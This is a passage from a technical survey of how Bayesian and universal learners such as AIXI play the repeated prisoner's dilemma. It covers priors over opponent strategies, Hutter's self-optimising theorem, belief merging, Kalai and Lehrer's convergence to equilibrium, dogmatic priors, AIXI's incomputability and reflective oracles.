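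Since the mistake loses little reward, the agent is more willing to make it. Cooperating first is now better only when $p$ exceeds $1/(2\gamma)$, or about 0.56. At $p = 0.2$, the agent defects, with an expected return of 11.84 against 11.2 for cooperating, although it would have cooperated if the alternative to constant defection had been grim trigger. At $p = 0.05$ it also defects. In both cases, once it sees that its opponent cooperated, it cooperates from round two onward. The agent therefore cooperates in round one over a wider range of $p$ when the alternative is grim trigger, but with the forgiving opponent it cooperates in the long run for any nonzero $p$.

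The agent may also be uncertain whether its opponent would punish defection. Suppose it assigns probability $p$ to grim trigger and $1-p$ to an opponent that always cooperates. Both behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so it can tell them apart only by defecting. Cooperating forever earns 20 points. Defecting forever earns 12 against grim trigger and 30 against the opponent that always cooperates, so the agent cooperates only if $p$ is above 0.56. If the opponent may instead be either tit-for-tat or a player that always cooperates, the agent can defect once as a test and return to cooperation if the opponent retaliates. It does this unless it is at least about 92% sure that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat.

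| The agent is unsure between | Belief in the first needed to cooperate in round one, at γ = 0.9 | The same as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger and constant defection | 0.11 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat and constant defection | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Grim trigger and constant cooperation | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat and constant cooperation | 0.92 | 1 |

A more patient agent is more willing to cooperate in the first three cases and more willing to defect in the fourth. Only the third case is dangerous for a very patient agent. It cooperates in the first case, and in the second and fourth it defects as a test that does it little harm.

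An agent can also fail to find out that its opponent would forgive a defection. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to constant defection, 9% to grim trigger and 1% to tit-for-tat, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. It defects in round one, because defecting is worth 10.2 points and cooperating 10.1. If the opponent cooperated in that round, the agent then assigns 90% to grim trigger and 10% to tit-for-tat, both of which defect in round two. To find out which one it faces, the agent would have to cooperate once while the opponent defects. The best plan that does this is worth 9.83 points, and defecting forever is worth 10, so the agent keeps defecting. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, both players then defect forever, although a single cooperative move by the agent would have made the opponent cooperate again.

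*Thompson sampling* avoids this failure. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. In the example, it would sooner or later draw tit-for-tat and apologise. Leike proves that the value of this policy converges to that of the optimal policy and that, if the environment allows recovery from mistakes, its total loss compared with optimal play grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Recovery is impossible against grim trigger, so a Thompson sampler that draws "always defects" in round one does no better than the Bayesian agent.

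### The self-optimising theorem

All of these examples involve two or three possible opponents. For larger classes, the main general result is a theorem from Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per round converges to the best average that an agent who knew the environment could get. He proves that if a class has any self-optimising policy, then the Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

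The proof is short. Let $V_\nu$ be the total expected reward over $m$ rounds in environment $\nu$, with $V^*_\nu$ the best possible, $V^{\xi}_\nu$ the Bayesian agent's and $V^{\pi}_\nu$ that of some other policy $\pi$. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of $V_\nu$ over the class, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than $\pi$'s. The true environment $\mu$ contributes $w_\mu(V^*_\mu - V^{\xi}_\mu)$ to this average, and no environment contributes a negative amount. Hence

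$$V^*_\mu - V^{\xi}_\mu \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu\big).$$

If $\pi$'s shortfall per round goes to zero in every environment, the right-hand side divided by $m$ goes to zero as well, and so does the Bayesian agent's shortfall per round.

We can apply this to an agent that gives probability 0.05 to grim trigger and 0.95 to constant defection, without discounting. Let $\pi$ cooperate in round one and then play the best reply to the opponent that round one reveals. This policy loses 1 point against constant defection and nothing against grim trigger, so the Bayesian agent can fall short by at most $0.95/0.05 = 19$ points against grim trigger, however long the game. Defecting in round one of an $m$-round game sets off the punishment and loses $m-1$ points, so the agent can't do that in a game of more than 20 rounds. Direct calculation gives the same answer,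 since the agent cooperates in round one when $p > 1/m$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to grim trigger. With $p = 0.05$, it defects in round one of a 15-round game and cooperates in round one of a 25-round game.

Because of the factor $1/w_\mu$, the bound is weaker for opponents with a smaller starting weight. If the true opponent has a starting weight of one in a million, the bound is a million times the average shortfall of $\pi$, and it rules out very little until the game is extremely long. Hutter gives a rate for finite classes of *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. The shortfall per round then shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold longer game reduces the bound to a tenth. The comparison policy in his proof acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$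 rounds, estimates how the environment works, and then exploits the estimate. This works well against tit-for-tat, but against grim trigger the random play would almost immediately include a defection, and the opponent would then defect for the rest of the game.

Hutter also proves that the Bayesian agent is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Leike shows that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't determine whether the agent cooperates.

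### Which opponents meet the condition

The theorem's condition applies to a whole class of opponents, and grim trigger alone does not violate it. The condition holds for the pair of grim trigger and constant defection, as the example shows, but fails for grim trigger and constant cooperation. A policy that never defects averages 2 points against the constant cooperator, where 3 are available. A policy that defects early averages 1 against grim trigger, where 2 are available, and a policy that defects halfway through gets less than the best available average against both. No policy is self-optimising for this pair, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the Bayesian agent. Hutter lists repeated games among the classes that admit self-optimising policies and defers the proof, but this claim can't hold for repeated games against arbitrary opponents. AIXI's class contains both of these players,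 so the theorem does not apply to AIXI.

The condition holds if tit-for-tat replaces grim trigger. When the class consists of tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection, an agent can defect in round one, cooperate in round two, and identify its opponent by round three. This loses a few points in total but does not lower the long-run average. Over a long enough lifetime, a Bayesian agent over this class therefore averages close to 2 points per round against tit-for-tat, which requires cooperating in nearly every round.

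Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, give general conditions for such an opponent. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average is still attainable after any finite sequence of actions. Grim trigger is not recoverable, because one defection lowers the best attainable average from 2 to 1. They call an environment *value-stable* if recovery is also fast: after any $k$ actions, an agent that learns which environment it is in can catch up with one that played optimally all along, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. Tit-for-tat is value-stable. Even after a million defections, cooperating once restores mutual cooperation, and the agent loses only 2 points compared with one already in good standing. Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has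 a self-optimising policy.

The speed of recovery matters because the agent doesn't know whether an apology will work. In one counterexample, the first action always gives 1 point. The second gives 0, except that in some environments it gives 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken the first. This resembles a resentful partner who forgives only after a run of apologies longer than the total number of past defections. An agent that has defected for a thousand rounds must apologise more than a thousand times in a row to find out whether its partner will forgive it. If the agent keeps testing, its average repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below in the environment where the second action never gives points. If it stops testing, it can miss the 2 points. No policy is therefore self-optimising for this class of environments, even though recovery is always possible.

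A weaker guarantee holds for unforgiving opponents. Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case value, the average per round that an agent can still be certain of after the most damaging history. This is 1 point for grim trigger and 2 for tit-for-tat. Under conditions that both opponents satisfy, a single policy attains at least the worst-case value in every environment of a countable class. Against grim trigger, always defecting is enough to achieve this value.

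Poland and Hutter avoid the problem through their choice of prior. Their simulated agent has a uniform prior over the probabilities with which an opponent might respond to the last round. A grim trigger player forgives with probability exactly zero, and a uniform prior gives no weight to any single value, so the agent always expects some chance of forgiveness. If it has cooperated after a defection $n$ times and never received cooperation in return, it still puts that chance at $1/(n+2)$. The theorem and the simulation therefore both apply to an agent whose prior, in effect, excludes the unforgiving opponent.

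### A known last round

Suppose both the agent and its opponent know that the game has exactly $m$ rounds, and the opponent plays tit-for-tat to the end. In every round but the last, cooperating loses the agent 1 point immediately but gains it 2 in the next round. In the last round, it only loses the point. So the agent cooperates for $m-1$ rounds and then defects, which earns $2m+1$ points. In a ten-round game this is 21, one more than it would earn by always cooperating. By the same reasoning, if the agent has defected earlier, it should return to cooperating even as late as the second-to-last round.

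The result changes if the opponent is a rational player who reasons in the same way. Both will defect in the last round. Both know this, so they also defect in the second-to-last round, since nothing they do there can affect the last. The same argument, called *backward induction*, removes cooperation from every earlier round. It requires both players to be rational and their rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

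A universal learner does not start with that knowledge. Its prior includes many kinds of opponents, rational or not, and if it assigns enough probability to those who reward cooperation, it cooperates even though it knows when the game will end. In the earlier two-round example, the agent cooperated in the first round if it thought tit-for-tat more likely than constant defection, and the same threshold holds for a game of two million rounds.

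A small doubt about the other player is enough to restore cooperation, even between rational players. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that one player, COL, assigns a small probability $\delta$ to the other player, ROW, being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise ROW is rational, and everything else is common knowledge. They study sequential equilibria, in which each player's policy is the best available from every point of the game onward, given beliefs updated by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

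If ROW ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, COL knows that ROW is an ordinary rational player, and by backward induction both defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, a rational ROW would lose more from this than the 1 point it could gain by deviating, so it plays exactly as tit-for-tat would. COL can foresee that ROW will reciprocate cooperation until near the end, whether or not ROW is a tit-for-tat player. COL therefore mostly cooperates too, even if it doesn't believe ROW is likely to be a tit-for-tat player.

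Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper bound that depends on $\delta$ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If no other equilibrium is at least as good for both players and better for one, then with the payoffs used here, neither player defects while more than $3 + 8/\delta$ rounds remain. That is 83 rounds for $\delta = 0.1$ and 803 for $\delta = 0.01$. A doubt of one in a hundred is therefore enough to ensure cooperation for more than nine-tenths of a 10,000-round game, but with the same doubt the bound does not guarantee any cooperation in a 500-round game. Kreps and colleagues point out that the bound is loose. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even at $\delta = 1$, where COL is certain of facing tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round.

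The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which ROW is rational and COL knows it, but ROW isn't sure that COL knows. ROW then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving COL, and COL pretends to be deceived because both earn more that way. Doubt about payoffs has a weaker effect. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, the players cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium but not in others. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation is also possible in equilibrium when the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge.

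A simplicity prior gives tit-for-tat some weight, so a universal learner always allows for the possibility that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, as players do in the model of Kreps and colleagues. But in that model each player also knows how the other will play if rational, whereas two universal learners would have to learn this about each other.

### Fixed, receding and infinite horizons

The agent's horizon can be fixed at a known last round, receding (always the same number of rounds ahead), or infinite with geometric discounting. Against a known tit-for-tat or grim trigger player, agents with any of these horizons cooperate if they look far enough ahead, but they play differently at the end. To cooperate with an opponent it considers unlikely, an agent must look much further ahead than with a known one.

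| Horizon | Opponent known to be tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Grim trigger with probability 0.05, otherwise constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed last round | Cooperates until the last round, then defects | Cooperates first if the game has more than 20 rounds |
| Receding | Cooperates in every round if it looks at least 2 rounds ahead | Cooperates first if it looks more than 20 rounds ahead |
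| Infinite, geometric discounting | Cooperates in every round if γ is above 0.5 | Cooperates first if γ is above about 0.952 |

For the receding agent, the count of rounds includes the current one. At every step it plans to defect in the last round of its window, but it never does because the window has moved forward by then. This inconsistency is harmless here and even sustains cooperation. If the window shrank to one round, the agent would defect, and tit-for-tat would punish it for one round and grim trigger for the rest of the game.

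Averaging reward over an infinite future without discounting is too permissive. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat a million times and then cooperates forever gets the same average, 2 points per round, as one that cooperates from the start.

Hutter's theorem also has a version for discounted reward, which usually requires the horizon to grow. With a constant $\gamma$, a period of exploration always takes up the same share of the remaining value, so an agent can't make that share negligible by waiting. Hutter concludes that geometric discounting does not allow self-optimising policies for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. He instead lets the weight of round $k$ fall as $1/k^2$, which makes the agent more patient over time. Against a known tit-for-tat player, such an agent cooperates in round $k$ if the next round counts for more than half as much as the current one. It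 defects in rounds one and two, where the ratios are 0.25 and 0.44, and cooperates from round three onward, where the ratio is 0.56 and rising.

This early impatience makes the agent defect immediately against a known grim trigger player, because, measured from round one, cooperating forever is worth about 3.29 and defecting forever about 3.64. The agent then earns 1 point in every later round. Had it started with the weights of round two, it would have cooperated forever. This outcome is consistent with the discounted theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy available after the history it has actually produced. Once grim trigger has begun to punish, the best policy is to defect.

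## Limit theorems for two learners

So far the other player has followed a fixed policy, but now suppose that it learns too. Take two agents like the one in the grim trigger example, each with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each gives probability $p$ to a grim trigger partner and $1-p$ to a constant defector, and cooperates in round one if its $p$ is above 0.11. If both have $p = 0.2$, both cooperate, each becomes certain that it faces grim trigger, and they cooperate forever. If both have $p = 0.05$, both defect, each becomes certain that it faces a constant defector, and they defect forever. If one has 0.2 and the other 0.05, the first cooperates once, sees a defection and defects from then on. The second concludes that its partner plays grim trigger and will now always defect, so it keeps defecting too.

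In all three cases the agents eventually predict each other perfectly. Each agent learns from the other's early moves, so a pessimistic belief can cause the behaviour that confirms it. A learner can also be as unforgiving as grim trigger without aiming to punish. The agent with $p = 0.2$ never cooperates again after a defection in round one, because it has concluded that cooperation would be wasted on its partner. Ryabko and Hutter's guarantees for forgiving opponents therefore don't automatically cover opponents who learn.

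### Merging of beliefs

The main theorem about two learners rests on an older result about prediction. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution over the whole infinite sequence of moves, given the policies that both players actually follow. Let $\xi$ be one agent's own distribution over the same sequences. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if every event with probability zero under $\xi$ also has probability zero under $\mu$, then

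$$\sup_A \big|\,\xi(A \mid h_{<t}) - \mu(A \mid h_{<t})\,\big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

with $\mu$-probability 1. The event $A$ can be anything about the infinite sequence, including "the partner defects infinitely often", which no finite record can settle. This is *strong merging*: the agent's probabilities for all such events come arbitrarily close to the true ones.

A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition. If the partner's actual policy has weight $w > 0$ in the agent's prior, then $\xi(A) \ge w\,\mu(A)$ for every event $A$, so every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\xi$.

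For a partner who never randomises, Leike gives a simple argument that also limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the agent gives probability 1/2 or less to the move its partner then makes, the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole record falls by at least half. This probability can't fall below $w$, the starting weight of the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis predicted every move with certainty. The agent can therefore make at most $\log_2(1/w)$ such mistakes, which is ten if the partner's policy starts with weight 1/1024.

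The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. A partner who cooperates until round one million and then defects can be described by a short program, and an agent that has seen 999,999 cooperative moves will probably mispredict the next one.

An agent that discounts the future needs accurate predictions only for the rounds within its effective horizon. *Weak merging* is enough for this, because it means that predictions become accurate for any fixed number of rounds ahead. Laplace's rule of succession merges weakly with a coin of any bias, but no predictor merges strongly with coins of every bias. Weak merging is the relevant standard for an agent like Poland and Hutter's. Its uniform prior gives no weight to any exact response probability, so it has no grain of truth about a partner with fixed response probabilities, but it can still learn to predict that partner's next few moves.

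### From accurate predictions to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) applies merging to infinitely repeated games. The players know their own payoffs and see every move after each round. Each treats the other's current move as independent of its own, which excludes the copy environment, and plays an exact best response to its beliefs. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, play is within $\varepsilon$ of the play in some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

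The proof has three steps:

1. Because each player has a grain of truth, its beliefs merge with the truth, so it comes to predict the actual course of play accurately.
2. Each player is already playing a best response to its beliefs. Once those beliefs are nearly right about what will happen, the players are in what Meulemans and colleagues define as an ε-subjective Nash equilibrium: each policy is optimal given the player's own beliefs, and those beliefs are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth about actual play.
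3. The players may still be wrong about what would follow a move that they never make. Kalai and Lehrer show that some Nash equilibrium nevertheless produces the same play, or nearly the same play if the beliefs are only nearly right. To construct it, leave both policies unchanged along the actual course of play. If player 1 ever departs from that course, let player 2 respond as player 1 expected it to, and do the same with the roles reversed. Each player's beliefs about its own possible deviations are now correct, so each policy really is a best response to the other.

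For example, suppose that two players always cooperate, that each believes the other is a grim trigger player, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Each predicts every move correctly, so neither has a reason to revise its belief. But these two policies are not in equilibrium, because either player could earn a discounted total of 30 points instead of 20 by always defecting. If each policy is changed to respond to defection as the other player expects, both players become grim trigger players. The new policies are in equilibrium and produce the same moves. So the theorem is about the players' moves, and the policies behind those moves need not form an equilibrium.

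Kalai and Lehrer show as a corollary that players don't need to know each other's payoffs. If players are unsure of these payoffs and start in an equilibrium of the game that includes this uncertainty, they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the real game. So even if a player at first suspects that its partner might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, the two will end up in an equilibrium of the actual prisoner's dilemma.

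### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike illustrates the theorem with a small example in the prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the example is a version of grim trigger with a planned time for its first defection, which may be never. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use the same example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

The best response to any belief over this class is also in the class. Once either player has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the agent should too. Until then, the history contains only mutual cooperation, and the agent only has to decide when to defect if its partner hasn't done so first. Such a plan is a version of grim trigger with a planned date for the first defection.

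To choose the date, the agent can compare defecting now with waiting one more round. Waiting loses 1 point in the current round, whatever the partner does. In the next round it gains 2 points if the partner is still cooperating, because the agent then gets 3 instead of 1. If $q$ is the probability that the partner will still be cooperating in the next round, waiting is better when

$$q > \frac{1}{2\gamma},$$

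which is about 0.56 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With the payoffs in Leike's example, the threshold for $q$ is $1/(3\gamma)$, or about 0.37. This comparison covers only a wait of one round. A fully optimal agent also considers longer waits, because the chance of lasting cooperation can be worth the risk of one bad round.

Suppose each of two agents gives probability $g$ to its partner never defecting first, and nearly all the rest to its partner defecting from round 10 onward. The other dates share a minute weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both agents cooperate for eight rounds. The totals from round nine onward are then:

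| Plan from round nine | Partner's date is round 10 | Partner's date is never |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in round nine | 12 | 12 |
| Defect in round ten | 11 | 12.8 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects | 10.1 | 20 |

Continued cooperation is the best plan if $g$ is above about 0.19. If both agents have $g = 0.3$, they cooperate in rounds nine and ten. Their cooperation in round ten rules out the main alternative to grim trigger, and they cooperate forever. If both have $g = 0.1$, both defect in round nine, one round before either expected the other to, and they never cooperate again. If only one has $g = 0.1$, it defects in round nine and the other follows in round ten.

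All of these outcomes are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In the second case, the tiny weights give the agents a grain of truth, because both considered a defection in round nine very unlikely but not impossible.

Once tit-for-tat is added, the class no longer contains all its own best responses. For example, at $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that assigns probability 0.2 to tit-for-tat and 0.8 to constant defection defects in round one, then cooperates from round two onward if its partner cooperated in round one. This policy differs from tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, and from every version of grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation after a defection. A partner whose prior covers only the enlarged class therefore assigns this policy zero probability. The class could be enlarged again to include it, but agents could then hold new beliefs whose best responses might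 still be missing.

### Why equilibrium does not imply cooperation

The many equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma are an instance of a general result, the *folk theorem*. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium gives them any pair of average payoffs that they could produce by some pattern of moves, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 point per round by defecting, and its partner can prevent it from getting more by also defecting. Sufficiently patient players can therefore get any feasible pair of averages in equilibrium if both are above 1.

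This includes quite unequal arrangements. Suppose the players repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice, and then A defects while B cooperates. If either departs from the cycle, both defect forever. A averages 2.33 points per round and B averages 1.33. B is most tempted to defect in the round just before A defects. At $\gamma = 0.9$, B's discounted total from that round onward is about 13.4 if it keeps to the cycle and 12 if it defects, so it keeps to the cycle even though A exploits it every third round.

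The theorem determines the outcome only for impatient players. Cooperating in a round always loses 1 point, so a player cooperates only if its future payoffs make up for the loss. A player can average at most 2.5 points per round if its partner gets at least 1, so cooperating can raise its future payoffs by at most 1.5 points per round. For $\gamma$ below 0.4, the discounted value of this increase is less than 1 point, so no equilibrium contains any cooperation. Impatient learners that satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions must therefore eventually defect almost all the time.

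For more patient learners, the equilibrium depends on the priors. In the example with planned dates, changing $g$ from 0.1 to 0.3 for both agents replaced permanent defection with permanent cooperation. Similarly, Leike points out that two agents that use Thompson sampling need not converge to cooperation, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on the randomness of their policies.

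### Why rich classes tend to exclude their best responses

The planned-date class is very small, and several results show that larger ones are hard to find. The standard illustration is *matching pennies*, in which two players each choose a side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and otherwise the second wins. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with equal probability for each side.

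Leike summarises a result that John Nachbar proved in papers of 1997 and 2005. For games like matching pennies, no class of policies has all four of these properties:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The class still contains a policy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- **Purity.** For every policy in the class that randomises, the class contains a deterministic policy that only makes moves to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
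- **Consistency.** Each player always has an ε-best response within the class.

The conflict is clearest when the second player in matching pennies has a deterministic best response in the class. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for the first player that makes the same move as the second player in every round, and so always wins. But if the second player learns to predict this opponent, it should win nearly every round, so its policy wasn't a best response.

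A similar problem arises in prediction without any game. For any predictor, there is a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the predictor is wrong at least half the time. In matching pennies, each player would like to produce such a sequence for the other. To do so, it has to work out what the other predicts, which takes at least as much computing power as the prediction itself. Adding policies to the class makes the mixture over them harder to compute, and the best response to that mixture harder still. For the class of all computable policies, the best response can be incomputable and therefore outside the class.

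Nachbar's result, in the form Leike gives, does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma. It requires that no player has a weakly dominant move, and defection is dominant. It also requires that the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself with a single fixed move is less than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. In matching pennies, with 1 point for a win, these payoffs are 0 and 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 1. The games differ because players in matching pennies have to be unpredictable, whereas two constant defectors or two grim trigger players can predict each other perfectly and still be in equilibrium. Two AIXI agents playing the prisoner's dilemma still lack a grain of truth about each other.

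Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, proved that in some very simple games, players who are unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. Their model adds a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff, and the added numbers make the probability of an exact tie zero. Both players therefore choose deterministically. If they could predict each other, the loser would switch, so they either fail to predict each other or don't act rationally on their predictions. This argument doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defection remains dominant after small changes to the payoffs and equilibrium doesn't require randomising.

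A learning theory can avoid these results by dropping one of the assumptions. The planned-date class violates symmetry. Swapping the moves turns a policy that cooperates until round 10 and then defects forever into one that defects until round 10 and then cooperates forever, which isn't in the class. Classes built with reflective oracles violate purity, because they contain randomising policies that no deterministic policy in the class can imitate. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply to them either, because such a class is countable and cannot include arbitrary real-valued disturbances of the payoffs.

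Another option is to give up exact rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about its opponents, tests it frequently against their recent moves, and adopts a new one when the hypothesis fails. The players' policies are only ε-best replies to their beliefs. These players differ considerably from a universal learner, which keeps all its hypotheses at once and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

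### Untested beliefs when the rewards are unknown

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the payoff table, so they can be wrong only about how their opponents would respond to a move. AIXI must also learn the rewards, which makes untested beliefs far more damaging. Leike and Hutter show how a *dogmatic prior* can therefore keep an agent following almost any computable policy $\pi$.

Start with any universal mixture $\xi$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Then build the new mixture

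$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no experience can change their relative weights. The agent's belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it deviates, it expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so the value of deviating is at most

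$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon .$$

As long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from continuing with $\pi$, its only optimal action is to continue.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let $\pi$ be constant defection and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the payoffs divided by three to keep them between 0 and 1. The agent's belief in $\nu$ is then about 0.91, and it expects at most 0.09 per round if it ever cooperates, or about 0.27 points on the original scale. Defecting earns at least 1 point per round against any opponent, and the agent learns this from experience. It therefore keeps defecting even against tit-for-tat, however patient it is, although cooperation would earn 2 points per round. A small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the guarantee also hold in the early rounds, before the agent has learned how much defecting earns.

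A dogmatic prior can also lock in cooperation. If $\pi$ is constant cooperation and the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 2 points per round and never finds out that defecting would earn 3. But if the partner always defects, the agent earns nothing, so the value it expects from $\pi$ eventually falls below the threshold, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it will keep cooperating.

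Knowing the payoff table would protect the agent from this prior. In a real prisoner's dilemma, an agent can secure 1 point per round by defecting, whatever it has done before. An environment that gives zero reward forever contradicts the table, so an agent that knew the table would give that environment no weight. The worst punishment it could still expect is permanent defection by the other player, as grim trigger inflicts.

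Two Bayesian agents can fail to approach an equilibrium even when their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each prior includes the other agent's policy. Leike gives an example in which two such agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first agent repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. With suitable dogmatic priors, both agents continue like this forever, although the first could win every round by always playing heads. They never approach an equilibrium, even though each correctly predicts the rewards it actually receives. Leike and colleagues attribute such failures to traps, since an agent that avoids a suspected trap never gathers the evidence that would correct its prior.

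Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general result. For any true environment with several agents, and any deterministic policies for those agents, there are beliefs that make the policies a subjective Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player could cooperate forever while the other defects forever. The cooperator gets 0 points in every round, but if it believes that defecting would also get it 0, it has no reason to change. This belief is false, but it fits everything the player has seen. So when rewards are unknown, any pair of deterministic policies can be a subjective equilibrium. The result does not show that such beliefs are likely, or that learners with a simplicity prior on a natural machine would have them.

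Kalai and Lehrer's result also weakens if the players can't see each other's moves clearly. Each player then has its own private record of the game, and the two records differ but are correlated. In 1995, Kalai and Lehrer showed that subjective equilibria in this setting need not match any Nash equilibrium. Bayesian players still converge, but only to a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, in which each plays a best response to its beliefs given its private record.

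Exploration can correct false beliefs about untried moves. A Bayesian agent explores somewhat, because it considers that information may improve its later decisions. But Meulemans and colleagues note that this is often not enough to overcome a belief that a move would be catastrophic. Thompson sampling explores more. If the agent with the dogmatic prior draws the hypothesis that its partner plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates for a while and learns that nothing terrible happens. But against a grim trigger partner, drawing the wrong hypothesis can end cooperation permanently.

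## Constructions in which learners can predict one another

Exploration can't help a learner whose prior excludes its partner. AIXI has this problem whenever it meets another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's moves, whichever universal computer defines the prior.

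### Why AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some program computes AIXI's policy. Another program could then run it as a subroutine and act as an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows AIXI's policy and reward 1 in every round after the agent first departs from it. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight $w > 0$. In this environment, AIXI receives no reward and learns to expect none from following its policy. But the environment is always consistent with the rewards AIXI sees, so its current weight never falls below $w$, and AIXI always expects at least $w$ from departing. AIXI should therefore depart once it expects less than $w$ from following its policy. Since AIXI can't depart from its own policy, no program computes that policy.

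Without a grain of truth, two AIXI agents are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other, but they might. If one of them always defected, the short program for constant defection would predict it perfectly. Two AIXI agents with the same prior, horizon and tie-breaking rule always make the same move, so the copy environment predicts every round of their game. But neither agent has a hypothesis that also correctly predicts how the other would respond to moves that never occur.

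AIXI's exact policy is, by default, not even limit computable. One cause is ties between actions. In the two-round game, cooperating first is better if tit-for-tat has a probability above 1/2. If the probability is exactly 1/2, a program's successive estimates may be 0.51, 0.498, 0.5003 and so on, and the recommended move can keep changing forever. The other cause is that programs in AIXI's class may stop producing percepts, while the standard infinite-horizon formula counts rewards only from futures in which percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter count all rewards and accept any policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the resulting agent is limit computable.

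### Why adding the missing policy doesn't help

Adding AIXI's policy to the class changes the mixture, and the class again lacks the best response to it. Adding tit-for-tat to the class of planned defection dates had the same result.

More powerful machines have the same problem. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that tells a program whether any ordinary program will ever stop. An agent with a halting oracle could predict ordinary programs, but predicting other agents with halting oracles takes a stronger oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which no oracle with definite answers is enough to compute the best predictor over the class of hypotheses that use it. A stronger oracle can compute this predictor, but the hypotheses that use the stronger oracle form a larger class, whose best predictor it cannot compute. Direct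 simulation doesn't work either, because if two programs each run the other before choosing a move, neither ever moves.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace this endless series with a single oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program $M$ and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. It means "Does $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle $O$ must satisfy two conditions:

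$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is yes}, \qquad \Pr(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is no}.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Repeated queries get independent answers.

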